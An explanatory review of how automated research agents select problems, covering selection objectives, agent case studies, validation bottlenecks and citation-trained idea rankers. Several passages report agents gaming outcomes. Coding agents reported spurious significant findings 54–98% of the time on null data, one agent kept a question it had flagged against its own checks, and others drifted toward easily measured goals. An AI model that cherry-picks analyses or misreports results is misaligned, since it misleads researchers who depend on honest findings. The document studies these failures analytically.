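# How automated research agents should choose which problems to work on

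## What it means for a research agent to choose a problem

A research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up results, with little human help. Most consist of a large language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search and a code interpreter. They have become cheap to run. *NanoResearch* (2026) found that three such systems averaged between $1.43 and $6.04 per research topic, including computing, for runs of one to two and a quarter hours. A more expensive system, FARS, reportedly spent $104,000 on more than 100 papers, or about $1,000 a paper, according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026).

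A research-selection objective is the rule, score or instruction that a person, institution or AI system uses to decide which problem to work on. A scientist who must spend two years on a question has a strong reason to ask first whether it is worth the time. An agent that can carry out a study for a few dollars and work through a hundred questions in a week lacks that reason, so its choice of problems depends more on its research-selection objective.

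### Three decisions

"Choosing a problem" covers several choices that different parties can make. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates three: setting the research area, formulating a specific question within it, and selecting which results to report. A good rule for one of these choices does not ensure that the others are made well. For example, a foundation might assign an agent to malaria, a worthy area by most standards, but the agent might then pick whichever malaria question has the tidiest public dataset and report only the analysis that came out well.

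The AI Scientist, an early system for automating machine-learning research from idea to finished paper, shows how people and software can divide decisions about which problems to pursue. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the user names a subfield, and the system proposes ideas within it and discards those too close to existing papers. The team filtered the outputs at each stage and sent three manuscripts to a conference workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. Because people selected those three, the one-in-three success rate is weak evidence of how often an unfiltered run would succeed.

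In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field, and told them to value importance and usefulness over the number of results. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas, and the agents chose the problems in every run. The agents produced 22 complete paper drafts and material for 23 more, across five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The researchers still decided which topics to write up, drawing on the agents' recommendations.

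In *Artificial intelligence for science*, Battleday and Gershman (2024) distinguished the "easy problem" of science, solving a problem that scientists have already specified, from the "hard problem", coming up with the problem in the first place. They considered the hard problem beyond the algorithms of the day. Agents now write their own questions, so the dispute is now about whether those questions are good. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting a problem is a different kind of task from solving one, because it depends on judgments of significance, practicality and need that are hard to specify formally. They limit the argument to the natural sciences and do not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics.

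The choice of what to report can undo careful choices of area and question. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5% for a valid test at the usual threshold. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because an agent that tries several analyses and settles on one has used the same data to pick the test and to run it. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its own search but still reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis came out significant.

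The wording of an agent's instructions can also change its conclusions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told two agents to favor, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a stated hypothesis. The estimates barely moved for either agent, but one agent's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. Low costs increase the temptation to select a favorable result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that trying one more experimental configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, and that many configurations are defensible.

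Agents are easier to audit than human analysts because an auditor can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues replay an agent on subsamples of its data and measure how much more often it picks the same analysis when the numbers look favorable. Correcting for that ratio brought the false alarm rate in their simulations back to near 5%.

### Co-Scientist and Robin work on goals that people set

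Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organization FutureHouse, are two of the best-known research agents in biology. Both appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and people supplied the goal for each.

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language. Specialized agents then propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses, scored with the Elo system used in chess. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lists the default criteria as fit with the scientist's goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. None of these covers how many people have a disease or how much a treatment would help them. A scientist can add such criteria, but the defaults don't assess whether the goal itself is worth pursuing.

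People still made many of the choices in the leukemia work. The team limited the system to 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, then chose acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, for laboratory testing. Oncologists picked five of the 30 top-ranked drug candidates to test, and three reduced the viability of leukemia cells in a dish.

Robin's case is similar, though its makers describe it more boldly. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a system for proposing treatments for any human disease, and reports applying it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells engulf more debris, suggested molecules that might do it, and analyzed the results after people had tested ten of them. A second round led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors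 already use for glaucoma. FutureHouse calls the intellectual framework entirely AI-driven. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Eye on AI* adds that the laboratory tests relied on experts' judgment of which hypotheses were most feasible. The two descriptions are a little hard to reconcile, but Robin did not choose the disease in either of them.

### Validation becomes the scarce resource

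Agents reduce the work in some parts of research far more than in others. Reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing code and analyzing data now take much less work. AACR reports the Robin team's estimate that the system cut the work needed to get ready for an experiment from more than 300 hours to less than two. The tests that show whether a hypothesis is true or a treatment works, from laboratory experiments to clinical trials, have not kept pace. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), borrowing the philosopher Karl Popper's terms, argues that agents make conjectures abundant, while refutations remain physical and institutional, and therefore slow and costly. Cells take time to grow, patients take time to recover or relapse, and regulators then need time to review the evidence.

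Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering, shows how little speeding up the first stage of a project can help. If a stage takes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* of its former time. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example where reading and hypothesis generation make up 5% of a project and become 100 times faster. A 100-week project then takes just over 95 weeks.

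This constraint is most severe in drug development. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the industry to seven lanes of traffic feeding one slow toll booth, where a faster car gets through no sooner. The booth is Phase 2, the first stage of clinical trials that seriously tests whether a drug works in patients. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) headlined their September report on the industry *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

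The bottleneck is tighter in some fields than in others, and it can be eased. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts formal mathematical proofs, which a computer can check at negligible cost, with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove such obstacles, and suggests that AI could ease one of them by matching patients to trials. Automated laboratories may also help, but so far they suit only some fields.

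Even when machines can check results, people still have to read them. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that fully reviewing their agents' output would take them months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Better models may not reduce this work. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), they can also produce more interconnected material for researchers to assess.

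A research-selection objective therefore has more to do with which ideas get tested than with which get proposed. When the oncologists tested five of the 30 candidate drugs they received, each test used bench time that could have gone to another drug. Google DeepMind raises the same issue for whole countries, asking how a national research budget should accommodate the testing if agents propose the leading hypotheses across a field, each with an expensive test plan.

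### The criteria

Most answers to the question of how a research agent should choose problems use a small set of criteria. All of them also apply to a volunteer who has one free Saturday and must choose among many odd jobs around town.

*Importance* is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Fixing a school's leaking roof matters more than repainting a faded shop sign, because hundreds of children sit under the roof. *Tractability* is how likely a given amount of work is to make progress. A volunteer can patch the roof in a day but could spend a month on the school's cracked foundations and achieve nothing. *Neglectedness* is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. If forty people have signed up to clean the park and two to run the food bank, another volunteer probably does more good at the food bank.

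*Counterfactual impact* is the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If a volunteer mends a school's roof two days before the caretaker would have mended it, the volunteer's counterfactual impact is only two extra days without leaks. Neglectedness is often a rough guide to counterfactual impact, since somebody else will probably solve a problem that many people are working on. But people also neglect some problems because nobody can make progress on them.

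A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. Suppose the organizer of a volunteer project thanks whoever logs the most hours. Hours are easy to count and usually rise with useful work, until volunteers notice the rule and start choosing slow jobs. In research, citations often stand in for usefulness in the same way.

Health research has an unusually well-developed measure of importance, the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The count for a disease adds two parts:

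DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with illness × severity weight

The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Someone who dies at 50 and could have expected another 30 years loses 30 DALYs. Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 loses two. Funders can use DALYs to compare a disease that kills a few people young with one that troubles millions for decades, which they couldn't do by counting deaths or patients. The measure is still a proxy, and the weights depend on judgments about how bad each condition is. It also doesn't show whether research could reduce the burden. A later section combines burden with the chance of success and the cost to estimate expected health gain per dollar.

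A funder that knows what it wants can pay for it in two ways. A *push incentive*, such as a grant or a tax credit, subsidizes research effort whether or not the work succeeds. A *pull incentive* rewards only a finished product, through a cash prize or a period of market exclusivity during which competitors may not sell the same drug. Paying someone by the hour to look for a lost dog is a push incentive, and offering a reward for its return is a pull incentive. With a push incentive, the funder bears the risk of failure and has to judge in advance who is worth paying. A pull incentive shifts that risk to the researchers, and the hard part for the funder is defining success, because whatever meets the definition earns the reward.

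### Why drug policy is useful evidence

Research agents that choose their own questions have a track record of only months, while drug policy has steered research by explicit rules for more than forty years. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 and later schemes specified which diseases qualified and what the reward would be. Economists have since measured which drugs appeared, which would have appeared anyway, and where companies complied with a rule without serving its purpose. Few other attempts to direct research have a written objective, a large response and decades of data on the results.

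The analogy is weak in one respect, because companies respond to profit, while agents respond to instructions and training. A subsidy shifts a drug company's choices only where the extra money is enough to change which option is more profitable. An agent has no revenue to protect, and a small edit to its instructions may redirect it altogether. In one of Fujimura's development runs, 14 of 15 candidate questions concerned societal problems after a revision that dropped computer science as the set field and added a one-sentence hint. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how strongly an agent will respond to a new objective from how strongly a company responds to a tax credit. When an agent does exploit a loosely worded objective, the cause may be habits it acquired in training, which changing the reward on offer would not correct.

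The way rules fail carries over to research agents better than the size of the failures does. A rule relies on something an outsider can check, such as the number of patients with a disease or a p-value below 0.05, and whoever works under the rule finds the easiest way to satisfy it. Companies have used lawyers and market analysts to do this. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested did it within a single session, when they were asked for a compelling finding and the data contained none. The agent's speed also helps whoever writes the rule. A legislature waits years to learn how companies will respond to a statute, but someone writing an agent's objective can run the agent many times, read the questions it proposes, and revise the wording before any laboratory spends money on answering them.

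## An agent that wrote its own research questions

In late October 2026, Fujimura, of Otsuma Women's University in Japan, published an account of an agent that wrote and selected its own research questions. A person set only the research area, in a sentence or two. The account covers every evaluation run, so it doesn't leave out the weaker results. Before those runs, Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs and recorded how the proposed questions changed. The records suggest that an agent's choice of subject depends heavily on wording that its designer might consider minor.

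### The set-up

The research agent was OpenAI's Codex, an ordinary coding agent, running the model gpt-6.1-sol on a laptop with web search. It had 12 hours to produce a draft. It worked from an instruction document of about 7,300 words and a separate 2,400-word procedure for forming a research question. The instruction document named no field or topic, but it included a hint toward societal problems that researchers can study with open data.

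Two other models checked the work. The critic, gpt-6-astra, commented once on the agent's five best questions before the main study began. The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, received the finished draft with all its records, reran the analysis and wrote a referee's report. The agent then had two hours to revise. Another session of Claude Opus 5.5 restarted the agent after interruptions and passed on the review, but gave no research advice.

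### How the agent picked a question

The selection procedure had six steps.

1. The agent wrote down the first three questions that came to mind and labeled them obvious. It could still choose one of them, but could give it no more than 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. It listed at least six computing technologies that first became possible around 2024 or later and described what each one made possible. It then looked for fields outside computer science where people could not make some judgment because they had lacked that capability, and wrote at least twelve more questions.
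3. It put every question through six checks. Does the study really need the new technology? Has anyone already applied that technology, or an existing method, to the problem? Does the main result simply follow from definitions or from the way the data came about? Can public records confirm the AI's judgments? Can the agent get hold of the technology or its outputs? Would each possible answer change somebody's decision?
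4. It searched for earlier work on the top five questions and ran quick feasibility tests on the top three. It then scored every question from 1 to 5 on impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality, unpredictability, feasibility and strength of verification.
5. It sent the top five to the critic without revealing its scores, and recorded which of the critic's points it accepted.
6. It chose the question with the highest total on five of the seven scores. Feasibility and strength of verification did not count toward the total, though the agent had to narrow and rescore any question with a feasibility of 2 or less.

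The research-selection objective therefore came down to a sum:

total = impact + novelty + non-obviousness + generality + unpredictability

Impact is only a fifth of this total. A question that scores 5 for impact and 3 on everything else gets 17 points, so it ranks below one that scores 2 for impact and 4 on everything else, which gets 18. The cap on obvious questions lowers their totals by up to three more points, even though some problems come to mind first because they matter most. Neglectedness has no score of its own, although the search for earlier work covers part of it.

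The agent also graded its own work, and nothing outside it enforced the checks. In one evaluation run, it kept a question about weather forecasts even though it had noted that somebody could have studied the mathematics before 2024.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in subject

The first development run had no set field and no selection procedure. The agent listed two questions, chose a variant of the birthday problem (how likely it is that two people in a group share a birthday), and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. Fujimura then set the field to computer science for nine runs before removing that restriction. The table shows seven of the 13 runs.

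| Run | Model | Instructions about the area | Main subject of the candidates | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-6-sol | None | Mathematics (2 of 2) | Birthday problem |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; "AI-era problems" welcome | AI models and tools (9 of 16) | Errors in coding agents' edit tools |
| 6 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer science; readers are future research agents | AI models and research practice (16 of 19) | Whether agents check less when results support their hypothesis |
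| 9 | gpt-6.1-sol | Computer science; readers are people in the field | Computer systems (11 of 15) | Document retrieval |
| 10 | gpt-6.1-sol | Unchanged | Computer systems (9 of 15) | Workflow caches |
| 11 | gpt-6.1-sol | No field; hint about societal problems and open data | Society (14 of 15) | Chemicals in drinking water |
| 13 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same hint; start from recent technologies | Society (15 of 15) | Translation of Japanese weather warnings |

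In run 10, seven of the 15 candidates concerned compression, storage, caching or the removal of duplicate data. The instructions had placed similar limits on the run itself, and the agent seems to have turned its own working conditions into research topics. The next version of the instructions prohibited this. It also dropped computer science as the field, named new intended readers, and suggested themes such as "discovering societal problems using open data". With the same model, almost all the candidates then concerned societal problems.

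Runs 9 and 10 give a rough idea of how much the topics vary when the area setting stays the same. Fujimura counted seven matching pairs of candidates between the two runs. No candidate in run 11 matched any from either run, so the change of subject is unlikely to be due to chance.

Which edit caused the change is less clear, because Fujimura made several at once and never removed the field without adding the hint. Fujimura also classified the candidates without an independent check. The field setting did not fully determine the topic, either. In run 3, with the field still set to computer science, Claude Opus 5.5 chose to study third-party tracking on Japanese local-government websites. The same model used Japanese institutions and data for 14 of its 15 candidates in run 13, while gpt-6.1-sol used none in its societal runs.

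*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding with a controlled comparison. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computing, and all the agents within an area drew on the same library of papers. The study varied what the agents knew about the area, and gave some of them extra ways to search it or to read one another's proposals. In the area of automated research, one model's proposals covered 36 distinct tasks when the agents had no assigned topic, 39 when they had a map of the area's most common subjects but no topic, and 125 when each agent had an assigned topic. Papers by human researchers covered 200.

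Assigning topics improved the ideas themselves much less. Zhong and colleagues measured how closely the proposals matched papers that people published the following year. On average, the models' proposals matched those papers about 18% as closely as the papers matched one another. Blinded expert reviewers gave the proposals with no human counterpart the lowest marks for expected success, which lends little support to the idea that the low match reflects originality. An instruction can change an agent's subject without making it better at finding a good approach to that subject.

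No one has yet run Fujimura's agent with its selection procedure and no hint. The nearest evidence comes from older models. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told agents built on six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. In 11 of 18 runs the agents investigated their own thinking or nature, and in the other seven they set themselves projects. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy about the agent itself. Even this open-ended prompt may have encouraged the agents to study themselves, since it described their autonomy, memory and repeated cycles at some length.

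### What the agent chose in the evaluation runs

The five evaluation runs used the frozen instructions, which combined the societal hint with the search from recent technologies. The agent wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, and Fujimura sorted them into nine fields. Environment, disasters and water, and food and agriculture accounted for 43 questions, and health for seven.

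The five chosen studies were more alike than that spread suggests. One was about how much published forecasts reveal about the chance that several places will pass a temperature threshold together. Of the other four, one was about changes in tree cover, one about crop diversity in Switzerland, and two about wetlands in the United States. All four used annual satellite embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a year of satellite observations for each patch of land. The agent listed one such dataset, AlphaEarth, in all five runs. Its instructions forbade it to read earlier runs, although no access control prevented this.

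Fujimura attributes the convergence partly to the procedure and partly to the model, but did not vary the model in these runs. Language models do seem to have narrow habits of their own. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models the same sets of papers that had preceded real studies. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas started from a need to connect separate bodies of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

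The critic made between 21 and 26 points in each run, and the agent adopted most of them, which improved the studies. In the Swiss study, for example, the agent switched its reference data from a classified map to farmers' own declarations, because calibrating and checking against the same map would have hidden the map's errors. But the critique never changed which question the agent chose. The rules made such a change unlikely, since the critic saw only five questions and the agent could not use the critic's rankings or suggested topics as grounds for accepting or rejecting one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a critic with more authority would have chosen better.

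Two further models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each reviewed every final paper twice. Their average scores out of 5 were as follows.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Research question | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The agent chose its questions by adding up five scores, including novelty, generality and unpredictability. The outside models found little of these qualities in its studies, and in 19 of the 20 reviews they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. The agent may have overrated its own questions, or its list may not have contained better ones.

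These scores are weak evidence of the papers' absolute quality. All the reviewers were AI models, nobody calibrated their scores against human judgments, and the 20 reviews cover only five papers. Fujimura also decided to count the first of the five runs, originally a pilot, after seeing the results of three later runs. The paper reports this as a deviation from the registered plan.

### Adding one researcher's taste

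Fujimura changed where an agent looked for questions. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot-navigation study from the California Institute of Technology, kept the task fixed and changed the source of advice about what to try next. The task was to train a simulated four-legged robot to cross rooms full of obstacles, including rooms up to four times as crowded as those it trained in. The team's earlier research loop had kept making small refinements to whichever design was performing best.

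The new loop required a written prediction before each experiment and a description of the result that would refute it, and nobody could edit either afterward. The team ran the loop twice, once with an added database called kkanbu. It held 54 statements about what one researcher considers good research, such as a preference for understanding why a method works over getting a high score. The team built it from twelve stated convictions and a series of interviews. The agents consulted it when they searched the literature, proposed an experiment, analyzed a result and decided what to do next.

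Neither version went back to refining the current best result. The agents refuted their own hypotheses in 20 of 27 completed experiments with the taste profile and 19 of 27 without it. The version without the profile trained the best robot controller, with a weighted success score of 91 out of 100, compared with 88 for the version with the profile. The version with the profile reached 92 by adding a filter that corrected the movements of an already trained controller. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of result, and they chose the filter's setting using the test data.

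The profile did affect where the agents looked. It named four places to search for improvements: the training data, the assumptions built into the model, the training objective, and adaptation after training, at test time. Agents with the profile tried all four and ran five experiments on test-time adaptation, which agents without it never tried in 34 experiments. The agents without the profile also repeated work. They rediscovered the same flaw in the training demonstrations in about seven separate lines of experiments before acting on it in one of them.

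Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loop's structure keeps the research honest and the profile determines its direction. A simpler explanation is that the profile contained the words "test-time adaptation" and the agents followed them, much as Fujimura's agent followed a sentence about societal problems. One extra line in the prompt might have had the same effect, but the team did not test that.

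The comparison has other weaknesses. A different researcher operated each version, and the shared instructions and scoring already reflected much of the researcher's taste. Zhang and colleagues also describe the version without the profile inconsistently. They state in the main text that it consulted no record of the researcher's taste, but in an appendix they mention a fixed digest of the profile for that version.

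Still, in both studies a person supplied the direction in words, either as a sentence about the area or as a record of convictions. In the navigation study, the two versions scored almost the same, so someone who tracked only performance would have missed that one of them was ignoring a whole type of solution.

Agents can also lose direction after they have chosen a reasonable question. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of agents the main questions from three published AI papers, withheld the answers, and counted how many of the original findings the agents recovered. The agents recovered 76% when asked whether a trained game-playing system makes plans, but only 42% on a looser task, which was to train small networks and explain how the networks remember and forget. On that task, they often worked on improving the networks' memory, which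 is easier to measure, and neglected the explanation.

Du and Chung call this a streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. To counter it, they used a supervising agent that held the others to their stated plans, and regular prompts to reconsider whether the work mattered. When they removed both, recovery on the planning task fell from 76% to 58%. An agent can also persist too long. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) lowered the priority of an obstacle each time their agent tried to overcome it. An objective for a long-running agent probably needs a rule for when to give up on a question as well as how to choose one.

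### Open data and checkable answers narrow the agenda

Fujimura's development runs suggest that the sentence describing the area in an objective, and even the one describing the readers, deserve as much care as the scoring system. The objective's opening line may matter more than the exact weights on novelty and impact.

Requirements that seem purely practical can also determine which questions an agent studies. The agent needed public data, and public answers to check its results against. These were reasonable requirements, since a laptop can't run a field survey and nobody can audit a claim without evidence. But combined with the requirement to involve a recent technology, they limited the agent to a few well-documented resources. In one run, the second-highest-scoring question was whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't get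 access to the model.

The same requirements affect what a finished study measures. All five final papers report agreement with published labels or forecasts, which is a proxy for the outcome that motivated the work. One wetland study, for example, measured how well its results matched an official inventory but did not measure water on the ground. Bisht and colleagues describe a similar problem in battery research, where a system may optimize how well a material conducts ions because that is easy to specify, and give less attention to manufacturability, recyclability and environmental impact.

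A filter for open data matters especially when the objective is supposed to favor neglected problems, because problems that few people have studied often have little public data. The filter could remove such a problem before anyone considers its importance. One way to reduce the damage is to score importance before applying the filter, and to keep a list of the important questions that fail only for lack of data. The agent can't answer those questions, but a funder could pay someone to collect the missing data.

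## Ranking ideas by predicted interest, citations and available data

Fujimura's agent judged its own questions against a written list of criteria. Other developers have instead trained models on the record of past science to learn which ideas did well. That record might consist of scientists' ratings, citation counts, or the topics researchers went on to combine. Whichever one the developers pick becomes the objective for selecting research, so the objective omits anything the record doesn't capture.

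### Predicting which ideas researchers will connect

The Science4Cast competition, which Krenn and colleagues described in a 2023 paper, used a network of concepts from AI research. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* describes how ten systems tried to predict which unconnected concepts, such as "generative adversarial networks" and "image synthesis", researchers would later connect.

The training signal was what researchers later published, which leaves out ideas they dropped because the idea was poor, nobody would fund it, or the result was negative and went unpublished. Khosrowi points out that this matters once somebody turns the predictions into recommendations, as Krenn and colleagues hoped to do. If a model assigns a high probability to researchers connecting two concepts, they will probably do so without help, so recommending the connection has little counterfactual impact.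 Recommending a connection can also bring about the research that the model predicted, an effect known as performativity.

Sourati and Evans addressed part of this problem in the same year, in materials science and biomedicine. Their network included researchers as well as materials and properties. Suppose a chemist has worked on a material and once wrote a paper with an expert on ferroelectricity, a kind of electrical polarization. That chemist is well placed to ask whether the material is ferroelectric. If nobody who knows the material is linked to anyone who knows the property, the idea may occur to no one even if it is sound. Sourati and Evans used the network to predict discoveries that people were well placed to make. They also used it to look for promising ones that people were not well placed to make, which they called "alien" hypotheses.

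They used the record of who had published on what, and with whom. That record leaves out what people read, heard from colleagues or tried without success, so some ideas that look out of reach may not be. It also doesn't show how much a discovery would matter.

### Asking group leaders what interests them

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, asked scientists directly how interesting they found AI-generated research ideas. Their system, SciMuse, gave GPT-4 the recent paper titles of two research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society and asked it for a surprising joint project. One of the two then rated the idea from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Altogether, 110 group leaders rated 4,451 ideas. The average rating was 2.4 and the most common was 1, though a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or a 5.

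These low ratings may have little to do with AI. In a small comparison, six group leaders in physics-related fields gave similar ratings to ideas from GPT-4, from the newer GPT-5.2, and from PhD students who had ten minutes per idea.

For some of the ideas, GPT-4 also received a pair of concepts to combine, chosen either at random or by a model trained to predict which new combinations would receive at least ten citations within three years. Ideas based on the model's pairs did slightly worse than those based on random pairs, averaging 2.35 against 2.45, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Heavily cited concepts tended to raise an idea's predicted citations but lower the group leaders' interest in it. Training on citations may therefore produce a different ranking than training on interest.

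Gu and Krenn then tried to predict which ideas would receive a 4 or a 5. They trained a small neural network on the ratings, using features of the concepts but none of the idea's text. They also had GPT-4o compare ideas in pairs without seeing any ratings. Given one idea with a high rating and one without, the neural network would rank the highly rated idea first 63% of the time and GPT-4o 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. About half of the network's top five ideas had high ratings, roughly twice the rate in the whole set. This signal is weak, but it could reduce the number of ideas a scientist has to read.

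Gu and Krenn treat interest as a sign that an idea deserves further thought, and distinguish it from importance and feasibility. Interest may also reflect familiarity. Group leaders gave lower ratings to ideas that paired them with someone from a distant field, but the study's data can't show whether they disliked the distance or just preferred their own subject. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists discount novelty and prefer AI-generated ideas that resemble their own, even after accounting for their ratings of an idea's quality. A model trained on such preferences would tend to recommend what experts already prefer. The ratings also come only from researchers, so they leave out others who might need the answer, such as patients.

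### Training a model to have "scientific taste"

The most ambitious recent attempt uses citations. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define the impact of a paper *p* as the number of citations it can expect over all future years:

impact(*p*) = E[c₁(*p*)] + E[c₂(*p*)] + E[c₃(*p*)] + …

Here cₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations in year *t*, and E is the expected value. They define taste as the ability to tell which of two papers will have more impact and to propose ideas that will have high impact.

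To teach the first ability, they assembled 720,341 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. A language model called Scientific Judge read the two titles and abstracts, predicted which paper had more citations, and was rewarded for correct answers. In the tests, an answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was swapped. The best version was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training and slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, at 81.6%.

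The same version of the Judge scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. It also predicted which of two papers had received higher scores from peer reviewers at a machine-learning conference (88.5%) or more attention online (86.3%). These results make it unlikely that the Judge had simply memorized famous papers. They also suggest that citations, review scores and online attention all partly measure what a research community currently favors.

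Both papers in a pair always come from the same field, so the Judge never learns whether one field deserves more work than another, which a funder would want to know. Abstracts also usually report results, and choosing between two finished papers is probably easier than choosing between two unanswered questions.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The Thinker wrote several ideas for each paper, the Judge compared every pair, and the training rewarded each idea according to the share of comparisons it won. Three other language models compared the Thinker's ideas from before and after training, and preferred the later ones 81.5% of the time.

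Most of this improvement seems to have come from the Thinker learning what language models rate highly in a research idea. In a control run, the team replaced the Judge with the same model before its citation training, and the resulting Thinker still won 73% of the time. The citation training added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 when the starting papers were newer than the training data. Nobody has carried out any of the ideas to see whether they work.

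### Agents and experts agree more about the past

*HybridQuestion* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) compared how AI agents and human experts judged past breakthroughs and open questions. Six language models nominated the major breakthroughs of 2025 and the most important questions for 2026 in five disciplines. People and AI agents then voted in two rounds. In the final round, ten professors and 30 agents each had ten votes to spread over 30 candidates. All the agents ran on GPT-5, and their instructions gave them different professional backgrounds.

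Zhao and colleagues analyzed the votes on the field of AI using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups spread their votes identically and rises as their votes diverge. The distance was 0.209 for breakthroughs and 0.352 for questions. Seven of the ten professors voted for a question about how to build evaluation standards that capture real-world reliability, but none of the 30 agents did.

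This evidence is limited because it comes from ten professors in one field. In an earlier round with 30 graduate students and 70 agents, the difference was slight and in the other direction, with a distance of 0.394 for breakthroughs and 0.370 for questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents match human judgment better when they imitate more senior experts, but the voting rules and the number of candidates also changed between rounds.

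Still, the past is very likely easier to judge, because journalists and researchers had already written about which results of 2025 mattered. Nobody could look up which questions would prove fruitful in 2026, and the professors may have been wrong about those too, so agreement with them is only a proxy for good judgment.

### AI use and the range of topics

If many scientists rely on similar tools, any bias in those tools could affect what science as a whole studies. The largest study of this, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics because much of the work that develops AI itself appears in those fields.

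To find papers that used AI, the team trained BERT, an older language model, to recognize them from their titles and abstracts. Checked against experts' labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1, a measure that falls with both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 papers, 0.75% of the total. The most common AI methods in these papers included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which long predate today's research agents.

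Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't and received 4.84 times more citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together, and measured how wide an area random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on topics related to a popular result without building on each other's work.

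Hao and colleagues examined why scientists used AI more on some topics than on others. The availability of data made a difference, but a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost none.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot show AI caused these differences. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may take up AI sooner, and might have published more without it. The advantage remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but such scientists can still have different prospects.

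The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. A compact cluster of new papers can't shrink the area covered by the other 99.25%. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied, which this comparison doesn't test. Part of the gap may come from wording, since papers that use the same method tend to use similar vocabulary.

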